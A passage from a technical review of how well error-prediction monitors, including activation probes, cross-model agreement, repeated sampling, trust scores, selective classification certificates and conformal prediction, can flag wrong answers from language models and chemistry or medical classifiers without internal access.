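AUROC = λ × AUROC(same problem) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(different problems)

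Here λ is the share of comparisons that are between two attempts at the same problem. Many studies use one attempt per problem, so λ is zero and a probe can score well just by detecting which problems are hard.

Bulut tested how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether a model will answer it correctly. The test covered 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and predicted each result from the model's other attempts at the same problem, without using the text of the problem or the answer. The AUROC was 0.873, within the range that published probes report. Bulut then rebuilt one of those probes, which reads a smaller model's activations after its first four tokens. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 when comparing answers to different problems, but 0.496, no better than chance, when comparing attempts at the same problem.

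The probe had therefore mostly detected how hard the problem was for that particular model, and hardly anything about how the attempt was going. This does not prove that an outsider could have done as well, because an outsider may find difficulty for a particular model harder to judge than difficulty in general.

### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, designed a test that removes shared difficulty. They used three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma, Llama and Qwen) and five question sets, three on facts and two on mathematics. For each target model, they trained probes to predict its results. One probe used the target's own activations after it had read the question. Rival probes used the other models' activations for the same question, and embeddings from a network of similar size. The rivals count as external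 monitors because they need only the question and a record of the target's marked answers.

Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A monitor that gave both models the same flag would be wrong about one of them whenever their results differed, so its average error rate would be at least 10% on the factual questions and 12.5% on the mathematics problems.

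Ashuach and colleagues compared the probes on all the questions, then, without retraining the probes, on only those where the target and a rival model had opposite results. The table comes from a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter model to the rivals. It gives the AUROC of the target's own probe minus that of the best rival model's probe, averaged over the network's layers. Each range covers the three sets of factual questions.

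| Target model | All questions | Questions where the models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +0.017 to +0.021 | +0.023 to +0.034 |
| Llama | −0.012 to +0.002 | +0.018 to +0.032 |
| Qwen | −0.010 to −0.005 | +0.015 to +0.016 |

Across the full set of questions, only Gemma's own activations had an advantage. Gemma's activations were also usually the best rival for predicting the other models, so Gemma may just represent questions better than they do. On the disputed questions, every model's own probe did better than its rivals, so the models evidently encode something about their own factual knowledge that the rival probes missed. In mathematics, the models' own probes had no such advantage, even on disputed problems.

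The factual advantage of about 5% that Ashuach and colleagues report is a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC, not a gain of five points. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the gain of 0.034 closed 6.8% of that distance, which implies that the best rival scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own probe about 0.53. Both are close to useless for flagging errors. At the best layer instead of the average one, the gain was 0.081, from about 0.48 to 0.56.

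The disputed questions also put rival probes at a disadvantage they would not have in ordinary use. If Llama's activations show that Llama knows an answer, a probe trained on all questions learns to treat this as a sign that Gemma knows it too, because the two models usually succeed together. But on a disputed question, Llama's success means Gemma failed, so the same sign misleads the probe. The gap therefore reflects both what Gemma's activations reveal about Gemma and this disadvantage of relying on Llama's. It is evidence that models encode private information, but it exaggerates how much an outsider loses by not having it.

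Where the advantage appears in the network is consistent with it coming from memory. In the early layers, which mostly encode the wording of the question, a model's own activations were no better than other models'. The advantage began around layer 10 to 15 and grew in later layers. Whether a model has stored a particular fact depends on its training, but the steps needed to solve a mathematics problem are much the same for every solver, so another capable model can judge how hard the problem is.

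Even for facts, most of what the probes detected seems to be familiarity with the subject. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each TriviaQA question to its names and nouns, a probe on the target model's activations kept 75% of its advantage over chance. An outsider can estimate some of this familiarity by counting how often a name appears in public text. On a set of school mathematics problems, the stripped questions were useless because words like "savings account" don't show how many steps a problem takes.

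### What models say about their own ability

A monitor without access to activations could ask the target model whether it can answer a question. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested this on six benchmarks with 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had to say yes or no before attempting the question.

On factual questions, the models' answers mostly followed a single shared scale of difficulty. The models largely agreed on which questions were harder but differed in how hard a question had to be before they said no. On general-knowledge questions, this scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. It also had a correlation of 0.59 with actual performance, but mostly because of questions that nearly every model got right or nearly every model got wrong. Without those questions, the correlation fell to 0.23.

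Moran and Whiting then tested whether a model's confidence contains any information specific to that model. For every pair of models, they checked whether the one that answered yes did better on questions where the other answered no. The correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged 0.037 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. A difference in overall strength can produce such a correlation without any self-knowledge, because a stronger model that answers yes more often will usually be right to do so. Among models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark but one.

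The exception was another set of mathematics problems, where the average was 0.072. The effect came from pairs in which only one of the models had been trained to reason at length. The reasoning-trained models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could, so the result does not show that they could predict their success before attempting a problem.

In seven tests, Moran and Whiting asked one model the same question 20 times and used the share of yes answers to predict its results. The average answer from all the models, each asked once, predicted that model's results better in six of the tests and about equally well in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.62 using its own answers and 0.75 using the average. An outsider could build a monitor this way by polling other models.

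These results concern models' outputs, but their activations may contain more information. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked six smaller models how confident they were of answering a question correctly. Predicting correctness from their stated confidence was often hardly more accurate than always guessing the more common result. A classifier using the model's internal signals at its first output token predicted correctness with about 75% accuracy.

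Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give an extreme case. They asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model said yes every time, so it was right exactly when the conclusion was valid. A probe on its activations separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, so the model encoded almost everything needed to predict its errors, even though its answers showed none of it. But a probe on a larger model, Phi-3.5, reached 0.990 on the same conclusions. An outsider who probed Phi-3.5 would therefore have predicted the small model's errors better than someone who probed the small model itself.

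### The case for internal access

Other studies report a clear advantage for question-only probes, which use a model's activations after it has processed the question and before it starts to answer. This advantage is plausible because, in chemistry, a classifier's own probability predicted its errors much better than novelty did, and routers have trouble predicting from the question alone how one language model will differ from the rest.

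Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested a simple probe on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over the TriviaQA questions it got right and subtracted the average over those it got wrong, which gave them a direction. The further a new question's activations lie along that direction, the more likely the model is to answer correctly. For comparison, they trained an external predictor on the same record of right and wrong answers, using OpenAI embeddings of the questions. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the six models.

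| Test questions | External predictor | Probe on the model's own activations |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, the training collection | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The external predictor was slightly better than the probe on the kind of question it had trained on, and came out ahead for five of the six models. On most other kinds, the probe was better, often by a wide margin. Neither was much use on school mathematics problems. The probe also needed few marked answers. It worked well with 160 and did as well with 2,560 as with about 48,500.

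This is the strongest evidence that an outsider misses something useful, because real users keep asking new kinds of questions. But the external predictor may have been a weak baseline, since question embeddings also did badly on new benchmarks in tests by Zhou and colleagues. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not compare their probe with one on another language model's activations. Ashuach and colleagues did, but trained and tested each probe on the same collection, so neither study shows whether another model's activations would predict the target's errors well on new kinds of questions.

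The choice of baseline also matters for mathematics. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, found that question-only probes predicted success on mathematics problems much better than the question's length or words did. For one small model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the words. This does not contradict the finding that mathematics involves no privileged knowledge, because the words in a question are a much weaker baseline than another model's activations.

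Lugoloobi and colleagues also had results from students on the same competition problems. The probes could recover both how hard a problem was for people and how often the model solved it, and the two differed. Probes trained on the model's results predicted its failures better than the students' results did.

The advantage of reading activations before the answer may shrink as models reason for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 86.6% at the lowest level to 92.0% at the highest, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at the highest level, so the activations still held some information that the simple probe could not use. But when a model does most of its work after reading the question, less of the outcome may be settled before that work begins.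 An external monitor that used the words of the question also did worse, with its AUROC falling from 0.68 to 0.58.

Access to a model's whole process of answering gives better predictions of its errors. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built a small network called Gnosis that reads a model's activations and attention patterns (which show the parts of the text the model draws on) over the question and the full answer. On mathematics problems, it predicted the errors of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with an AUROC of 0.96. Skywork, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that scores answers from their text, reached 0.89. Gnosis usually beat the outside judges, but on the mathematics answers of GPT-OSS-20B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.92 and Gnosis 0.85.

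Part of this advantage probably comes from training on graded answers from the model being judged, and an external monitor could be trained the same way. Much of what Gnosis learned was also not specific to one model. When Ghasemabadi and Niu trained it on the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and used it to judge the 4-billion-parameter version, its AUROC on mathematics was 0.93, only 0.03 lower than when they trained it on the larger model itself.

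An outsider can run an open model on each question and train a probe on its activations to predict whether the target answered correctly. This recovers much of what a probe on the target itself would find. In tests by Ashuach and colleagues, the best such probe came within about 0.02 of the target's own on familiar kinds of questions. The gap is likely to be largest on facts that some models have memorised and others haven't, and no one has measured it on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

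Internal access doesn't reveal every error either. Ashuach and colleagues cite a finding by Chi and colleagues (2025) that when models gave a wrong answer because they had recalled a false association, their internal states looked the same as when they recalled a true fact. If a model has firmly learned the wrong birth year for a painter, a probe may detect that the model remembers a year but not that the year is wrong.

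## What seeing the model's answer adds

Suppose someone asks two language models who directed *Jaws*, and one answers Steven Spielberg while the other answers George Lucas. A monitor that reads only the question has to treat both answers alike. If it also reads the answers, it can accept the first and flag the second, as long as it has some evidence of the correct answer. It needs no other information about either model. The evidence can come from labelled training examples, other models, or asking the target model again.

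### Comparing the answer with training examples

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed the trust score for models that sort inputs into classes:

trust score = distance to the nearest example of any other class / distance to the nearest example of the predicted class

They first discard a set share of the most isolated training examples in each class, which may be outliers.

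Suppose the molecules at 1, 2 and 3 in the toy training set are harmless and those at 4 and 5 are toxic. A new molecule at 3.8 is 0.2 from the nearest toxic molecule and 0.8 from the nearest harmless one. If the model calls it toxic, the trust score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the model calls it harmless, the score is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A score below 1 means a nearest-neighbour classifier would have given a different answer.

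Jiang and colleagues also tested a version that ignores the model's answer and divides the distance to the closest class by the distance to the second closest. For the molecule at 3.8, this ratio is 0.25 whatever the model predicts. A ratio this low means the molecule is much closer to one class than to the other, but it doesn't indicate whether the model chose that class. On five small benchmark data sets, with three kinds of classifier, the trust score was consistently better than this version at identifying both right and wrong answers. It also beat the classifier's own confidence. The comparison between the two distance scores is unusually direct evidence of what the answer adds, because they otherwise use nearly the same information.

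The trust score's advantage over the network's own confidence was small or absent on three image collections, and Jiang and colleagues call the result on CIFAR-100 essentially negative. They measured the distances behind the score in the network's own layers, which an external monitor couldn't do.

The trust score cannot detect an error when the nearest training examples have the label that the model wrongly predicted. If a toxic molecule at 2.1 sits among the harmless ones and the model calls it harmless, the score is 1.9/0.1 = 19, so the wrong prediction looks very safe. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a high score means the model probably agrees with the best possible classifier for those inputs, but that classifier can also be wrong. The score is also a poor measure of novelty. All the distance measures tried on the toy set put a molecule at 8 outside the domain,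 but if the model calls it toxic, the score is 5/3 = 1.7, higher than the 1.5 for a molecule at 3.6 with the same prediction.

### Comparing the answer with other models' answers

A monitor can instead run its own models on the same input. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built an ensembled monitoring model for a commercial product that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared the product, but its design and training data are secret. The monitor has five neural networks of different designs, trained on 18,370 labelled scans from a public competition. Each network classifies a scan as showing bleeding or not, and the monitor counts how many networks match the product's answer.

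The researchers tested this on 2,919 scans from their own institution:

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

Flagging every scan with any disagreement would catch 77% of the errors. The other 55% of scans would be accepted, with an error rate of 8.5%, compared with 20.3% for all scans. But 65% of the flags would be false alarms, and the AUROC at this threshold is only 0.70.

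The monitor also missed some of the product's errors. The product overlooked 532 of the 1,315 haemorrhages, and all five networks overlooked 117 of those 532. According to Fang and colleagues, the errors on which all five networks agreed with the product mostly involved very faint bleeding or features that closely resembled bleeding. They warn that agreement in such cases could give doctors false confidence. Nobody outside the company knows whether the product was trained on the same public scans as the monitor, which could make their errors more alike.

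Fang and colleagues recommend a stricter rule for scans that the product calls clear, flagging them only if all five networks disagree. Assuming that a radiologist would correct every flagged error, they estimate that accuracy on these scans would rise by 3.4% if 30% of patients had a haemorrhage, but by only 0.4% if 5% had one. The rate of unnecessary reviews would be 1.1% in the first case and 1.4% in the second. The monitor also needs thousands of labelled scans for each task. Still, Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) argues that most other methods need access that commercial products don't allow, and asks policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring after deployment.

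Fang and colleagues did not test how the five networks would perform without the product's answer. The monitor would then have to rely only on the networks' disagreement with each other, as with the toxicity ensembles that predicted other models' errors. If all five networks detected a haemorrhage that the product had missed, they would agree with each other, and the monitor would accept the scan.

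With language models, the second model does not even have to produce an answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give it the question and the target's answer, and record the probability it assigns to each token of that answer. Their score is

exp( −(1/T) Σ log pₜ )

where T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability of token t. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02, the score is 1/√(0.5 × 0.02) = 10. A higher score means that the answer surprised the second model more.

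On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, this score detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the target's own entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the target's probabilities are over possible tokens. The gain was largest when the target was confidently wrong. When Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-7B, the AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.50 for OLMo's own entropy. But when Llama-3-8B checked Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, the score did worse than Qwen's own entropy, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.82. The method fails when the second model gives the wrong answer as high a probability as the target did.

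Gorbett and Jana did not compare their score with a monitor that sees only the question. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that seeing the answer helps. Their predictor that also saw the chosen option did better than the ones that saw only the question, but it had also learned from more models' records.

### Asking the same model again

A monitor that can query the target model can ask a question several times and flag it if the answers differ. This method needs no labels or second model, but it takes more computing and works only if the model's errors vary from one try to the next.

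*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this with 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, collected by asking each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions. Its most common answer was wrong on 48% of those, compared with 52% of all questions. Requiring 80% agreement therefore rejected almost a quarter of the questions but hardly reduced the error rate.

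The method worked better for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini when it reasoned step by step. At the same threshold, coverage was 59% and the error rate fell from 42% to 28%. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer stayed the same on only 35%. A monitor that shuffles the options between tries could therefore expose some errors that plain repetition would miss. Ding also notes that a few questions may have wrong answer keys, which would exaggerate the error rates.

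GPT-4.1 is an old model, and repetition has given better results with newer models on easier tasks. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on legal documents under twelve repeated conditions. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave twelve identical answers on 77 of 93 items, and 66 of those 77 were correct. Claude Sonnet did so on 76 items, and 70 were correct. If a monitor accepted only answers that were identical all twelve times, 14% of the accepted Gemini answers and 8% of the accepted Claude answers would be wrong.

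*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that agreement among five answers from GPT-5-nano predicted whether the model was right with an AUROC of 0.90. In the same paper, routers that saw only the question achieved almost none of the possible gain from choosing among 15 models. Some of this contrast comes from the difference in tasks, since a router has to tell models apart and a monitor does not.

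Asking a model the same question repeatedly cannot expose an error that it makes every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of Llama-3-8B's false answers to reading-comprehension questions were identical across all ten tries. No measure of variation among those ten answers could distinguish such an error from a fact the model knows well.

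### Errors that models share

Using a different model as the checker solves this problem only if that model makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 20% and their errors are independent, they share errors on 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 8.8%. A checker with a correlation of 0.2 would lower it to 7.2%, and one that accepts only 10% of false claims, with the correlation still at 0.3, would lower it to 5.6%.

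In pairs drawn from 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, an average of 13.3% of false claims were accepted by both models, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. Probes on the models' activations lowered this to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers, so internal access did not make the two checks more independent. Pairing models from different families made little difference. With one kind of probe, the rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them.

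A monitor can detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. On three data sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 2% to 11% were. This method missed the rest because the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

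When a checker and the model are both wrong, a more accurate checker may be more likely to make the same mistake as the model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were also correlated among leading models judging which of two answers was better. The average correlation was 0.42 between models from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models.

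Using many models makes it less likely that all of them fail on the same question, but it still happens. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). On 79 graduate-level science questions, every model tested failed on the same 10 (12.7%) when it had to write its own answer. When the same questions were multiple choice, where lucky guesses help, at least one model answered each question correctly.

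These figures overstate what a monitor would miss, because models that all fail may still give different wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) counted only the cases in which four models agreed on a wrong answer. The models agreed on a wrong answer in 6 of 198 science problems, or 4 (2.0%) after the researchers excluded faulty cases. In one of those four, all the models gave an energy per mole while the answer key gave it per gram, so that error is partly a matter of convention.

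The rate can be much higher on hard questions in a specialised field. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that 13.4% to 22.3% of unanimous answers were wrong on three sets of medical questions, and 79.0% on a harder set. On the first three sets, the researchers asked again after adding retrieved documents that argued against the unanimous answer. This overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones, while telling the models to play devil's advocate overturned none. New evidence can expose some shared errors, but a monitor that relied on this test would still have missed at least 73.5% of the wrong answers on each set.

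## Setting the threshold and what can be guaranteed

Someone has to choose the threshold above which a monitor's score becomes a flag, whether the score comes from distances, past mistakes or other models. Klingspohn and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The first scores every training example and sets the threshold at a quantile of those scores, for example so that 95% of the examples pass. The leverage cut-off in chemistry is a similar rule. The second sets a target for the average accuracy of all accepted answers. The third limits the local error rate, which is the error rate among inputs with similar scores.

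The second and third rules require a record of the model's marked answers. Suppose a user sorts 1,000 marked answers by the monitor's score and divides them into five equal groups:

| Group | Errors among 200 answers | Local error rate | Accepted error if the monitor accepts this group and those above it in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 2 | 1% | 1.0% |
| Second | 4 | 2% | 1.5% |
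| Third | 10 | 5% | 2.7% |
| Fourth | 24 | 12% | 5.0% |
| Highest scores | 60 | 30% | 10.0% |

If the user wants an average error of at most 5%, the monitor can accept the first four groups. But 12% of the answers in the fourth group are wrong, which is bad for anyone whose questions mostly fall there. A 5% limit on each group's error excludes the fourth group and reduces coverage from 80% to 60%.

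The quantile rule controls how many familiar inputs the monitor rejects, but not how many of the accepted answers are wrong. If these inputs resemble the training data, a 95% quantile accepts about 950 of them. If the errors in the last group are spread evenly, about 9% of the accepted answers are wrong. The rule doesn't use the model's answers, so the threshold would be the same whether they were all right or all wrong.

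### Certifying the accepted error

A threshold that meets its target on a sample of marked answers may have done so by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, show how to limit that risk. In the simplest case, the threshold is already fixed and the user wants to claim that accepted error is below 2%. The user collects m new inputs that the monitor accepts and marks the model's answers. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.98ᵐ. This falls below 5% once

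m > ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3

so 149 accepted cases without a single error support the claim at 95% confidence. A model with an accepted error of 2% or more would pass this test less than 5% of the time.

If the user finds one error, the requirement rises to 236 cases. Rejected inputs do not count, so a monitor with 50% coverage needs about 300 marked answers to supply 149 accepted ones. Good models also often fail the test. A model with a true error rate of 1% on accepted inputs, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting 149 answers right in a row.

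Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how many cases a user needs for an 80% chance of passing. With a limit of 10% and a true accepted error of 5%, the user needs 179. If the user wants a separate guarantee for each of fifty groups, such as fifty kinds of request, each group needs 450, or 13,407 if the true error is 9%. For a single guarantee with a limit of 2%, a monitor with a true accepted error of 1.9% would need roughly 120,000 accepted cases for the same chance.

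Trying many thresholds and keeping the one with the best result would make the claim too optimistic. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method searches for a threshold in a limited number of steps and divides the permitted 5% risk among them. With 5,000 marked answers it takes 13 steps, so a test with no errors needs 276 accepted cases instead of 149.

The guarantee holds for any score, so an external monitor can use it, but with a poor score the monitor will either have low coverage or be unable to certify any threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv used the network's own class probability as the score and a confidence of 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, they could guarantee an error below 1% while accepting 78% of the images. On the harder CIFAR-100, they could accept only 21% of the images, even with a limit of 2%. Priye and colleagues' tests included a language model that chooses which software tool to call and is right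 83% of the time. On average, they could certify 80% accuracy for 79% of its calls, but 90% accuracy for only 17%.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes a different promise. It gives a range of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a simple version for models that predict a number. If the model already exists, the steps are:

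1. Collect n labelled examples that the model did not train on, called the calibration set.
2. Run the model on each and record the size of its error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted rate of misses. Call this error q.
4. For a new input, report the range from the model's prediction minus q to its prediction plus q.

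Suppose nine calibration errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.5, and the user permits 20% misses. The position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so q is the eighth smallest error, 0.9, and a prediction of 3.0 becomes a range from 2.1 to 3.9. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration set, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten errors, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being no larger than 0.9. This is true however good the model is, but a bad model has wider ranges.

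An outsider can carry out these steps because they use only the model's answers. But every range has the same width, so the ranges don't show which inputs are doubtful. The monitor can change this by dividing each calibration error by the monitor's score for that example, such as a distance, and multiplying q by the new input's score. Distant inputs then get wider ranges, and the monitor can flag inputs whose ranges are too wide to be useful.

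*Studying and mitigating the effects of data drifts on ML model performance* (Morger, Garcia de Lomana and colleagues, 2022) examines models that sort molecules into toxic and harmless. For each class, the method calculates the share of its calibration molecules that fit the class worse than the new molecule does. If this share is above the permitted error rate, the answer includes that class. The answer can therefore be "toxic", "harmless", both or neither. "Both" means the molecule is near the boundary between the classes, and "neither" means it fits neither class well. A monitor would accept answers with a single class and flag the other two kinds.

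Drug researchers have used conformal prediction since 2014 as an alternative to applicability domains. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender (2019), in *Concepts and Applications of Conformal Prediction in Computational Drug Discovery*, explain that it lets the user choose an error rate, whereas a distance can rise with error without showing how often predictions will be wrong. They also warn that a range can be valid but too wide to help a chemist choose between molecules.

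The error rate among accepted answers can be higher than the rate the method promises. Suppose the method permits 10% misses on 1,000 molecules and answers "both" for 500 of them. Those answers can't be wrong, so all 100 permitted misses can fall among the 500 single answers. If the user accepts only the single answers, 20% of the accepted answers would then be wrong. A user who wants to limit that error rate needs a certificate like Geifman and El-Yaniv's.

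Conformal prediction may not improve the monitor's ranking either. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (Srivastava and Kassetty, 2026) studied a common version that widens a model's own uncertainty ranges by a constant. Widening every range equally leaves their order unchanged, so rejecting the widest 20% removed the same molecules with or without the conformal step. In their tests, the widths of the widest ranges were more closely related to disagreement among the measured values of similar training molecules than to the novelty of the molecule being predicted.

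### Why the promise holds only on average

A 95% guarantee holds on average over the whole population of inputs, so it can hold even when the predictions are always wrong for a small group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predicted ranges are right for 95% of patients overall but never for those under 25.

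This happens with rare classes of molecules. In *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026) predicted which molecules pass from the blood into the brain, aiming for answers that contain the truth 90% of the time. The answers did so for 90.2% of all molecules, but for only 64.8% of those that can't enter the brain, the rarer class. In data on drugs that failed clinical trials because they were toxic, the figure for the toxic class was 4.2%. Calibrating each class separately raised the 64.8% to 90.3% and the 4.2% to 94.6%, but more of the answers then included both classes.

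Separate calibration works for groups that are named in advance and have enough labelled examples, but it cannot be extended to every input. According to Barber and colleagues, a method whose guarantee held for each input, without assumptions about the data, would have to give ranges of infinite average length. When inputs vary continuously, the calibration set almost never contains the exact input in question, and the true answer could jump at that point, as it does at an activity cliff. Even a 95% guarantee for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population needs ranges about as wide as a 99.5% guarantee for the whole population.

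### When new inputs differ from the calibration data

Both kinds of guarantee assume that future inputs come from the same source as the calibration data. A model is often outside its competence because this assumption has failed, so the guarantee can lapse just when the user needs it.

Srivastava and Kassetty isolated the effect by changing only the calibration set. The model predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat, and the test molecules had core structures missing from its training data. With a target of 90%, its predicted ranges contained the true value 84.1% of the time when the calibration molecules shared core structures with the training data, and 90.4% when they had new ones. On a second task, predicting entry into the brain, the ranges met the target with either calibration set. The better calibration set required measurements on 428 molecules with new core structures, which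 a company entering a new area of chemistry may not have.

A shift can also damage the ranking itself. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low, using increasingly distorted photographs and cancer images from a different hospital. It reports that as the shift grew, declining to answer no longer left the classifiers with the easy inputs, and they became confidently wrong. Moving the threshold cannot fix a score that no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

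### Reweighting

If the mix of inputs changes in a known way, the monitor can give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. The weight of an example is

w(x) = density of x among new inputs / density of x among calibration inputs

Suppose 80% of the calibration questions are easy, with an error rate of 2%, and 20% are hard, with an error rate of 10%. The average error rate is 3.6%. If 40% of new questions are easy and 60% are hard, each easy calibration question gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each hard one a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted average is 6.8%, which is the correct error rate for the new mix. Uneven weights make the estimate noisier, so 100 questions weighted this way give about the same precision as 50 equally weighted ones.

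This works only if the error rate on each kind of question stays the same and the calibration set includes every kind. If a third kind appears, the formula divides by zero because the calibration set has no examples of it. The weights must also be accurate. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) tested conformal prediction on the 15% of molecules farthest from the centre of each of five data sets. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the promised and actual share of answers that contained the truth.

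| Data set | No shift | Distant molecules | Distant, reweighted | Distant, reweighted, half rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames test | 1.2 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Heart toxicity (hERG) | 2.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| HIV inhibition | 0.4 | 18.3 | 9.8 | 2.2 |
| Tox21 toxicity tests | 2.5 | 43.7 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Entry into the brain | 3.5 | 45.8 | 35.3 | 27.0 |

Reweighting nearly restored the guarantee on Tox21 but did little for the Ames test, and the gap for entry into the brain stayed large. The last column comes from a version that keeps only the half of the test molecules best matched by the calibration set. Its guarantee does not cover the other half, which contains the molecules for which a monitor is most needed. Laghuvarapu and colleagues computed the weights from the predicting network's own features. An external monitor would have to use a separate representation, and its weights would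 depend on that choice.

### Fresh labels

Reweighting by inputs fails when the inputs look the same but the model's error rate on them has changed. Priye and colleagues simulated this with a system that sorts users' requests. They turned some of its confident correct answers into errors. When they changed 5% of these answers, new labels were needed to restore 91% accuracy among accepted answers, and coverage fell to 52%. When they changed 10%, no threshold passed the test.

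Recalibrating with new labels is often enough to restore the guarantee without retraining the model. Morger and colleagues trained models on older toxicity data and tested them on newer molecules or on a company's private measurements. In most cases, the predicted sets of labels included the correct one much less often than the guaranteed rate. Replacing the calibration set with more recent data usually improved this, and in many cases fully restored the rate, though more of the predictions became inconclusive. An outsider who can query the model and obtain new measurements could do the same.

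When labels keep arriving, the monitor can adjust continuously. To target a 10% miss rate, it could widen its ranges by 0.9 units after each miss and narrow them by 0.1 after each success. These changes cancel out at one miss for every nine successes, so the miss rate settles near 10% as long as the width stays bounded. This controls only the long-run average, and after a sudden change there will be a run of misses before the ranges adjust. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) instead calculates an upper limit on error among accepted answers for each time period, using labels for a random sample of that period's inputs. The sample must be random because labels from user complaints alone would not represent the accepted answers.

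### After the model is updated

An update to the target model can change its errors without changing its inputs. A monitor that sees only the inputs can't detect this, and reweighting can't correct for it. The old threshold can fail even if the new model is better overall:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 800 accepted inputs | 10 (1.3%) | 30 (3.8%) |
| Errors among 200 flagged inputs | 90 (45%) | 30 (15%) |
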